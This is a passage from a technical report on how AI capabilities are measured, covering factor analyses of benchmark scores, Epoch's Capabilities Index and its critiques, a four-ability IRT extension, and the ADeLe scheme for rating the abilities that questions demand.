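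Krakauer found no second component that passed parallel analysis, but in six of his seven analyses a second component could not have passed. In the analysis of all 19 models and five benchmarks, for example, the first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, which left 0.50 for the other four components combined. The second component needed an eigenvalue of 1.48 to pass.

Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the first component is removed, and he interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But removing the component produces much of this negative correlation by arithmetic. If five benchmarks load about equally on the component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively (0.59),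 as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53), which suggests two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

### A general factor with specific factors

In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the researcher decides in advance which tests load on which factors, and checks how well that structure reproduces the correlations between test scores. Setting enough loadings to zero also removes the freedom to rotate the factors. CFA can provide evidence against a proposed structure, but a good fit doesn't prove the structure is correct, since another may fit just as well.

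*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to individual questions from six benchmarks. In the table, RMSEA measures how badly a structure fits the correlations, so lower is better. AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers left out of the fitting, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

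| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability and six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which statisticians call a bifactor model. The chance of a correct answer depends on the general ability g and on a specific ability s for the benchmark that the question belongs to:

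P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀g + a₁s − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a₀ and a₁ are its discriminations for the two abilities. The bifactor model does better than a single-ability model on both measures. It predicts no better than a model with six unrelated abilities, but it fits the correlations between benchmarks much better. It is only slightly better than the third structure. The last structure fits best but predicts poorly, which suggests that it is flexible enough to fit noise.

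The specific factors don't correspond neatly to the benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Some questions also had more in common than any of the six structures could explain.

Larger models scored higher mainly on the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in that factor and 0.52 units in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The other five specific factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13 units.

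The study also used generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Differences between benchmarks, mostly in difficulty, accounted for 43% of the variation. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. Contributors may differ in their training data, methods and computing budgets, so the 9% is more than noise, though it doesn't represent an ability.

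### Convergent and discriminant validity

Showing that a factor labeled "reasoning" measures reasoning requires evidence from outside the factor analysis. The two usual kinds are convergent validity, where the factor correlates with other tests of reasoning, and discriminant validity, where it correlates less strongly with tests of different abilities.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a word for a complex ability, such as "reasoning", gets its meaning from how that ability relates to other abilities and to tasks. He wants researchers to write down how reasoning should relate to memory, knowledge and particular tasks before they build a benchmark for it. He suggests starting from theories of human intelligence, though he accepts that abilities in AI models may have a different structure.

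Haznitrama and colleagues report both kinds of evidence. They gave AI models a picture-based version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. Scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning, and at only 0.09 with the average of eleven general benchmarks. This is the pattern one would want, but the first correlation comes from six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Two other tests, of working memory and rule switching, correlated only weakly or moderately with the benchmarks that should have matched them.

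### Two verdicts on economic benchmarks

Zhu's August 2026 study addresses discriminant validity on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis publishes scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, such as handling requests from bank customers. Zhu calls these economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. Of 421 model configurations (a model run at two reasoning settings counts as two), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

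For the structural test, Zhu adjusted for release date and checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because only one factor passed parallel analysis. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but the estimates were imprecise.

For the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Predictions from the plain average explained 77% of the variance, and predictions from three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its confidence interval excluded zero, so by this test one number is not enough to summarize the scores.

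The two verdicts are answers to different questions, though Zhu presents them as a disagreement. Three factors can improve predictions without any of them being a separate economic ability, and they improved predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks at least as much as those of the economic ones. When the target was an economic benchmark, the eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks. And three factor scores let a regression weight the predictors differently for each target, which could help a little even if there were only one ability. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better. The evidence suggests that an average discards some useful information, but it doesn't establish that economic work draws on a separate ability.

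### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | How the structure was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Theory of human intelligence | General factor and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | Five factors, one dominant |
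| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | General factor and six specific factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | One component |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

Studies find different numbers of factors partly because they use different rules for deciding which to keep, but parallel analysis alone gave both one factor and five. This method keeps factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data. Kearns had about 45 times as many models as Zhu, so the random eigenvalues were smaller and weaker factors could be kept.

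The choice of benchmarks limits which factors can appear. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their 27 tasks tested language modelling directly. Most later leaderboards have no such tasks, so the factor could not appear there even if models still differ in that ability.

The choice of models matters because a wide range of sizes and release dates strengthens every correlation. Missing scores limit that choice, and they aren't missing at random. In Krakauer's data, only 42% of the cells have scores, because nobody ran the newest benchmarks on most of the oldest models and developers stopped reporting old benchmarks for new ones. Analyzing only models with complete scores removes many that would show whether the structure has changed.

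Near-duplicate models are another difficulty. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than 4,000 independent models would. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 to 591 for this reason, and got very similar results from two less strictly filtered samples. Duplicates mattered more in Zhu's data, where keeping one entry per base model raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%.

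### What factors reveal about a change between two models

These studies describe differences among many models. To apply them to one new model and its predecessor, a tester has to assume that the old loadings still hold for the new model. This assumption, called measurement invariance, failed in the IQ studies. If it is reasonable here, the general factor is a useful baseline. If a benchmark score rises much more than its loading on the general factor implies, the rise suggests a specific cause, such as a new skill or leaked answers.

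Changes specific to one test can be large. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate that models set up with a chat template (the format used for conversations) were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, the test of following instructions, but 0.22 units lower on the general factor. A tester who saw only the higher IFEval score might have mistaken it for general progress.

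The bifactor model has one general ability and six specific ones but only six benchmark scores, so two AI models can have identical scores on every benchmark and still differ in their abilities. Suppose each score equals 0.8 times the general ability plus 0.4 times the ability specific to that benchmark, and all six scores rise by 0.8. The general ability may have risen by 1, or it may have stayed the same while each specific ability rose by 2. Answers to individual questions can help distinguish these cases, because questions on the same benchmark depend on the general and specific abilities to different degrees.

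The first explanation looks far more likely if the specific abilities vary independently, as the bifactor model assumes. But training a model for all six benchmarks at once would violate that assumption. Krakauer notes that AI companies do optimise for known benchmarks, which makes models different from the people psychologists designed these methods for.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Maimon and colleagues compared two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

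For dangerous capability thresholds, the main limitation is which benchmarks the leaderboards include. None of these studies found a factor for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but one was very unlikely to emerge from the benchmarks they used.

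## Epoch's single capability scale and what it leaves out

Zhu and Krakauer had to leave out more than half of their models because those models lacked scores on some benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by assuming that one ability explains all the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the index to put models and benchmarks on one scale, even when two models have no benchmarks in common. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

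### Fitting the index

The model behind ECI is

performance = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

C is a model's capability, which Epoch reports as its ECI. D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. The slope corresponds to that theory's discrimination parameter.

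Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

Epoch observes only the scores, so it has to estimate C, D and α together. It can do this because most models have been tested on several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, so the second must be 20 points harder. Model B has been tested only on the second and scores 73%, so B must be 20 points more capable than A. The formula predicts that B would score 95% on the first benchmark.

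Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the single-scale method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and the paper excludes models with three or fewer scores.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both choices are conventions, so the ratio of 150 to 130 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

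In November 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each number instead of one best value. The scores of the two anchor AI models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other AI model's range describes its position relative to them.

### From index points to benchmark scores

The same ECI gain can mean a big improvement on one benchmark and almost none on another. For example, GSM8K (school arithmetic) is easy and FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) is hard, at least for models from 2025. With a slope of 0.15 for both and difficulties of 110 and 157 respectively, the formula comes close to most of the scores Epoch AI lists for models released up to September 2025. These round numbers are illustrative, not Epoch's own estimates.

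| ECI gain | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 110 to 120 | 50% to 82% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| 140 to 150 | 98.9% to 99.8% | 7% to 26% |
| 150 to 160 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 26% to 61% |

In the middle row, α(C − D) for the hard benchmark is 0.15 × (140 − 157) = −2.55 before the gain and −1.05 after it. Applying σ to these values gives scores of 7% and 26%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 ECI points per year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so the gain in each row represents roughly nine months of progress at the frontier.

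Inferring capability from scores is harder near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 0.15, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.3 ECI points, but one from 98% to 99% corresponds to nearly 5. A few leaked questions could therefore distort the ECI of a model tested only on saturated benchmarks. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### Residuals

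A residual is a model's actual score minus the score its ECI predicts. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten benchmarks with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.15. Its successor scores 70% on one of them and 50% on the other nine. The single capability value that best fits the ten new scores by least squares predicts 52% on every benchmark. ECI rises by only about 0.5 points, or two weeks of frontier progress, while the residuals are +18 percentage points on one benchmark and −2 on the others. If that one benchmark tests how well models exploit software flaws, the small rise in ECI obscures the change that matters most for safety.

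Epoch's data for Claude Opus 4.1 show a similar pattern. With extended thinking off, the model had an ECI of 138.6 and scored 40% on a mock mathematics competition. With it on, the ECI was 140.6 and the score was 69%. Based on other models' scores, a two-point rise in ECI should have added about 12 percentage points on that test, but the score rose by 29. The FrontierMath score rose only from 6% to 7%. The cause is known in this case because the model was the same and only the extended thinking setting changed.

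Usually the cause is less clear. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model built for programming, scored 35% on GSM8K, although the formula above predicts about 2% from its ECI. It may be unusually good at arithmetic for its size, or its training data may have contained very similar questions, and the residual doesn't show which.

Residuals are more informative when they form a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

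They also looked for signs that companies train for well-known tests. Capability estimates were slightly higher on benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported than on the others, by about two and a half months of frontier progress. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences just as large. This result is only mildly reassuring, because a company may train for a test without reporting its score, or report a score without having trained for it.

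Epoch also publishes versions of the index for single subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability using only its mathematics or software engineering scores. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model at 160, and less well elsewhere.

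The domain-specific versions of the index can reverse a ranking. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's mathematics ECI was a record 170, but its software engineering ECI was 164, three points below Fable 5.1's. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes the same strength in software engineering in most generations of Claude. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics ECIs of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECIs.

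However, the subject versions can't show whether models as a whole have improved faster at mathematics than at coding. Epoch's method scales them all to rise at the same overall rate as the general index, which hides any faster progress in one subject that every developer's models share. A skill that no benchmark tests also leaves no residual. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, for example, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate cyber version.

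### Correlations and "Claudiness"

A single scale works reasonably well because models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so benchmarks in the same category predict each other only a little better.

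Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of release dates, as in the leaderboard studies. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so the small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is uncertain.

Epoch also ran a principal component analysis in late 2025, described in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component, which had positive weights on the benchmarks that contributed most to it, accounted for about half the variance. That is less than the 75% to 90% in several of the leaderboard studies, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks, which include video questions, computer-aided design and games, are more varied.

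The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on tests where a model acts as an agent:

- The Agent Company, which simulates office work (0.42)
- OSUniverse and OSWorld, which involve operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35)
- the Factorio Learning Environment, based on a factory-building game (0.33)

This component's largest negative weights were on two visual tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness".

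A model that improved only on agentic tasks would become more "Claudy" without getting worse at anything, so the negative weights don't show that training for agentic work harms vision or mathematics. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which may have exaggerated the resemblance between models from one company. Still, later results for software engineering and mathematics, obtained with a different method, show part of the same pattern, so the pattern probably isn't just noise.

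### One ability or many

Epoch offers two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them at once.

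The two worlds can produce identical benchmark data. Suppose that every benchmark score, on a standardised scale, is

score = 0.85z + e

where e is unrelated from one benchmark to the next. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.85², or 0.72, close to Epoch's median. In the deep world, z is an ability of the model. In the contingent world, it could be the developer's budget, spread across dozens of separate training projects. The equation and the correlations are the same, and adding more models or more ordinary benchmarks wouldn't help.

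The difference matters for skills that nobody has tested. In the deep world, a higher ECI is evidence that the model has improved at planning cyberattacks, even if the developer never trained it for that. In the contingent world, a higher ECI is evidence only about the skills that developers worked on.

Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would make little sense if one ability improved everything. But that spending also fits the deep world if training on one specialised task helps with many others. The truth is probably in between, with some abilities transferring much more widely than others.

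Epoch suggests testing whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the general component. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent world, because no developer would have worked on that skill. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test. Training a model on only one subject and measuring what else improves would be more direct, because the experimenter would know what the model had been trained on.

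### Four abilities instead of one

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four abilities and added human test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce this, because the formula predicts that a test-taker with a higher C will score higher on every benchmark.

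The extension uses multidimensional item response theory, in which several abilities contribute to each score:

performance = c + (1 − c)σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, the λs are the benchmark's loadings on them, d sets the difficulty, and c is the floor set by guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. This assumption is questionable for tasks that need several skills at once, but a version that required every skill failed to converge.

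Even the additive version didn't give a single answer at first, because only 6% of the possible scores were available and many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted them equally well. This is the rotation problem again. The researchers added two assumptions. The first orders some of the human groups, so that an expert, for example, is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. The second, which is softer, is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. Repeated runs still produced two different sets of abilities with the first assumption alone, but they all produced the same set with both.

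The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons) |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ |

By late August 2026, the best models had probably passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, as had every model since 2023. Many of those models could do little useful research, so scores on this axis seem to depend more on wide recall than on scientific skill. On agentic capabilities, the best models were around the level of a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not experts.

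The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version, by a margin about 30 times its stated uncertainty. This is strong evidence that one number leaves something out, but weaker evidence for these particular four abilities. Part of the improvement may come from including humans, who differ from AI models in ways that the models don't differ from one another. Runs with three abilities gave inconsistent results, but that doesn't prove four is the right number. Four of the ten final runs also placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

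The second assumption, that new releases improve, is a particular problem when explaining score gains. If a new model has few scores that bear on one ability, its estimate for that ability comes largely from this assumption. The clearest case is legacy question answering. Nobody had run the benchmarks that define it on the newest models, so a reported gain there would mostly reflect that assumption.

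The scientific axis is also too broad for dangerous capability thresholds. It combines WMDP's biology and chemistry questions with ordinary science questions and FrontierMath, so a model could score higher on it by getting better at physics or by learning more about pathogens.

### Whether equal steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It says other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that Epoch has no basis for treating equal gains as equally impressive, because the size of a step depends on the curve that Epoch chose.

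Under Epoch's S-shaped curve, a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark represents twice as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%. Under a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and both fitted about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance. The data therefore give little basis for choosing between these two estimates of relative gains.

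The essay concedes that this choice alone makes little difference overall, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks. Its larger concern is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, one could stretch or squeeze any part of the ECI scale and adjust the curves to keep the predicted scores the same, so only the order of the models would be fixed.

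The benchmarks in the index also change over time, and those with steeper slopes influence it more. For a model near 145, ten extra points on ARC-AGI would raise its ECI about 2.6 times as much as ten extra points on WeirdML, if both tests were equally noisy. According to the essay, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time, so the index may have shifted towards their strengths. That would exaggerate the speed-up Epoch reports, from 6 points per year for non-reasoning models to 14 for the frontier since reasoning models arrived.

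This explanation is plausible but unproven, as the essay admits. Older benchmarks may have shallower slopes only because most of the tested models scored close to the maximum, and a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern. Refitting the index with different curves and sets of benchmarks would show how much of the speed-up depends on these choices. In a similar test, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and found that the average pace of progress hardly changed. But random removal doesn't test for a bias that most of the newer benchmarks share.

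The objection only slightly weakens the claim that one model is more capable than another, at least on the index's mix of tasks. It weakens claims about how much a model improved more seriously. A doubling in the rate of progress, which is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, has a clear meaning only if a point on the scale represents the same amount of ability before and after the doubling.

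## Rating questions by the abilities they demand

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from the questions, whereas factor analysis and Epoch's index start from scores and infer abilities from them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They listed a set of abilities and had a language model rate how much of each ability every question demands, before looking at which questions the tested models got right. If one ability improves, scores should rise on the questions that demand it.

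The ADeLe Team argued against factor analysis in a 2026 essay. An ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, creates no differences between their scores, so it can't appear as a factor. Each new generation of models changes which abilities vary, and the team thinks this is a main reason why one study found three factors and another only one. Epoch's index has a similar weakness, because its scale can shift when models or benchmarks are added. The team also argues that having only one to three abilities is inconsistent with models' uneven performance. This argument is weaker, since the bifactor model of Hardy and colleagues combines a strong general ability with six specific ones. But the first objection is sound, and ADeLe avoids the problem by estimating a model's abilities from that model's answers alone.

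### The scales

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven measure demands on cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and "mind modelling" (working out what others believe or want), and five measure demands on areas of knowledge. The last two measure what makes a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or online, and volume is how long a competent person would need. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

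Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tie the levels to the human population. A random group of 10 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can meet a level-1 demand. For level 2 the group is 100 people, for level 3 it is 1,000, and so on. Raters follow a written description of each level and three example questions rather than calculating these probabilities.

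The levels can be hard to apply. In one classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look, you have to realise that she still believes the marble is in the basket. Almost any adult can do this, so by the population definition the question belongs near the bottom of the mind-modelling scale. Yet the 2025 paper suggests it may be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

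OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

### Reading an ability from a curve

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's ability in natural science. Few questions demand only that, so Zhou and colleagues keep every question on which no other demand is rated higher than natural science. This leaves 3,785 questions. They calculate the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

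P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(x − a)))

Here x is the demand level, s is the steepness of the curve, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, a is 4.3 in natural science. The formula resembles those in item response theory, but the difficulty comes from the ratings rather than other models' scores.

The reported ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which equals ln(1 + exp(sa)) / s. For a fairly steep curve, this is almost the same as a, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. If s is 1 and a is 4, the area is 4.02. But if a weak model has a flat curve with s = 0.3 and a = 2, its reported ability is 3.5, well above a.

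An ability score has an advantage over a percentage because it doesn't depend on how many of the questions are hard. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. If testers repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, the percentage would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each demand level and the ability score would stay the same.

### Same total, different profiles

Consider an invented test with 800 questions. Half mainly demand reasoning and half mainly demand knowledge, and each half has 100 questions at each level from 2 to 5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models and for a successor to Model A, calculated from the curve with s = 2.

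| Main demand | Level | Model A | Model B | Successor to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2 | 98 | 88 | 100 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 88 | 50 | 98 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 50 | 12 | 88 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 12 | 2 | 50 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 88 | 98 | 88 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 50 | 88 | 50 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| All questions | | 50 | 50 | 61 |

Models A and B have the same total score, but A's abilities are 4 in reasoning and 3 in knowledge, while B's are 3 in reasoning and 4 in knowledge. A's successor has a total 11 points higher than A's. Its reasoning ability is 5, and its knowledge ability is still 3. Nearly all of the gain comes from reasoning questions at levels 4 and 5, because A already answered most of the easier ones correctly.

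Of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-405B answered 68% of the questions correctly, and a DeepSeek reasoning model with only 14 billion parameters answered 70%. The two models probably relied on different abilities to reach similar scores, since very large models generally scored higher on knowledge than small ones, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logical and quantitative reasoning.

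Reasoning models also did better at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling. The mind-modelling result is based on only about 300 questions, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution. In each of two model families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning. The DeepSeek and Llama models also differ in base model and training data.

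### Benchmarks that don't match their labels

The same ratings show which abilities a benchmark demands. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities each was said to measure with those it measured according to the ratings. The overlap was at most 40%, and for nine of the 14 it was zero. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions, for example, was supposed to test logical reasoning but mainly distinguished levels of knowledge in applied and social science.

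A benchmark with zero overlap can still involve the claimed ability. A benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its questions demand that ability at a range of levels. A test on which every question needs moderate reasoning would fail this standard, even though nobody could pass it without reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to examine claims about whether language models can reason. GPQA, which developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, demands a lot of knowledge but only moderate reasoning. Its harder "Diamond" subset demands slightly less reasoning than the full set. A higher GPQA score may therefore reflect more knowledge. The same seemed to be true of higher scores on the four-ability index's science scale.

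In other cases the label was right. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 62% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13% on the hard half. The hard half has many more questions at reasoning level 4. That level is close to the model's ability, where a small rise in demand causes a large drop in success.

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also dispute *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper in which models failed at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there were enough discs. They attribute the failures mainly to volume, because the reasoning ratings stayed in the middle of the scale. That is plausible, but following a simple procedure for hundreds of steps without a mistake is arguably part of reasoning too.

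### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model on the 18 demand ratings and unguessability. The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

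| Information used | New questions, known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The full set of ratings predicts best on new tasks and new benchmarks, which is good evidence that the ratings carry information about difficulty. It is weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities, because six ratings predict almost as well. On new benchmarks, asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 gives 0.70, only 0.05 less than all 19 ratings. For two of the four DeepSeek models, that one rating predicted slightly better than the full set.

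These predictors also learn directly from the ratings and each model's record of successes and failures, without using the ability profiles. When Zhou and colleagues predicted success from the gaps between a model's abilities and a question's demands, the best of three versions reached 0.76 on the questions they had used to estimate the abilities. The profiles are easier to interpret than the trained predictors but contain less of the information that helps predict success.

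### Errors in the ratings

GPT-4o sometimes gets a rating badly wrong. For applied science, the human raters put one multiple-choice question, about the results of fertilisation, at level 0, and GPT-4o put it at level 4. When GPT-4o took the test, it answered correctly, so this easy question counted as a success at a high level.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much such errors matter. Shuffling the answer options of 200 questions hardly changed the ratings. Ratings by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the human consensus nearly as well (0.83) and led to similar predictions.

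They also checked whether GPT-4o tended to give wrong answers to the questions it had misrated. The average correlation was close to zero (−0.06), but this is less reassuring than it looks because the correlation ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied science, with roughly 50 questions per scale.

Random errors in the ratings are a minor problem when comparing an old model with a new one, because both answer the same questions with the same ratings. Consistent errors are more serious. If GPT-4o tended to rate questions that require obscure knowledge as requiring difficult reasoning, a model that learned more facts would appear to reason better.

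### Demands that rise together

Even perfect ratings would not always separate one ability from another, because hard questions are often hard in several ways at once. In the ADeLe questions, the demand for abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other demands. The rule for selecting questions allows ties, so a question rated 5 on every scale counts towards all 18 abilities.

Suppose half of the level-4 reasoning questions need little knowledge and the other half need level-4 knowledge. The old model answers 80% of the first half correctly and 20% of the second, an average of 50%. The new model has more knowledge but the same reasoning ability. It answers 80% of the first half correctly and 60% of the second, an average of 70%. The reasoning curve therefore rises by 20 percentage points at level 4, although reasoning ability hasn't changed.

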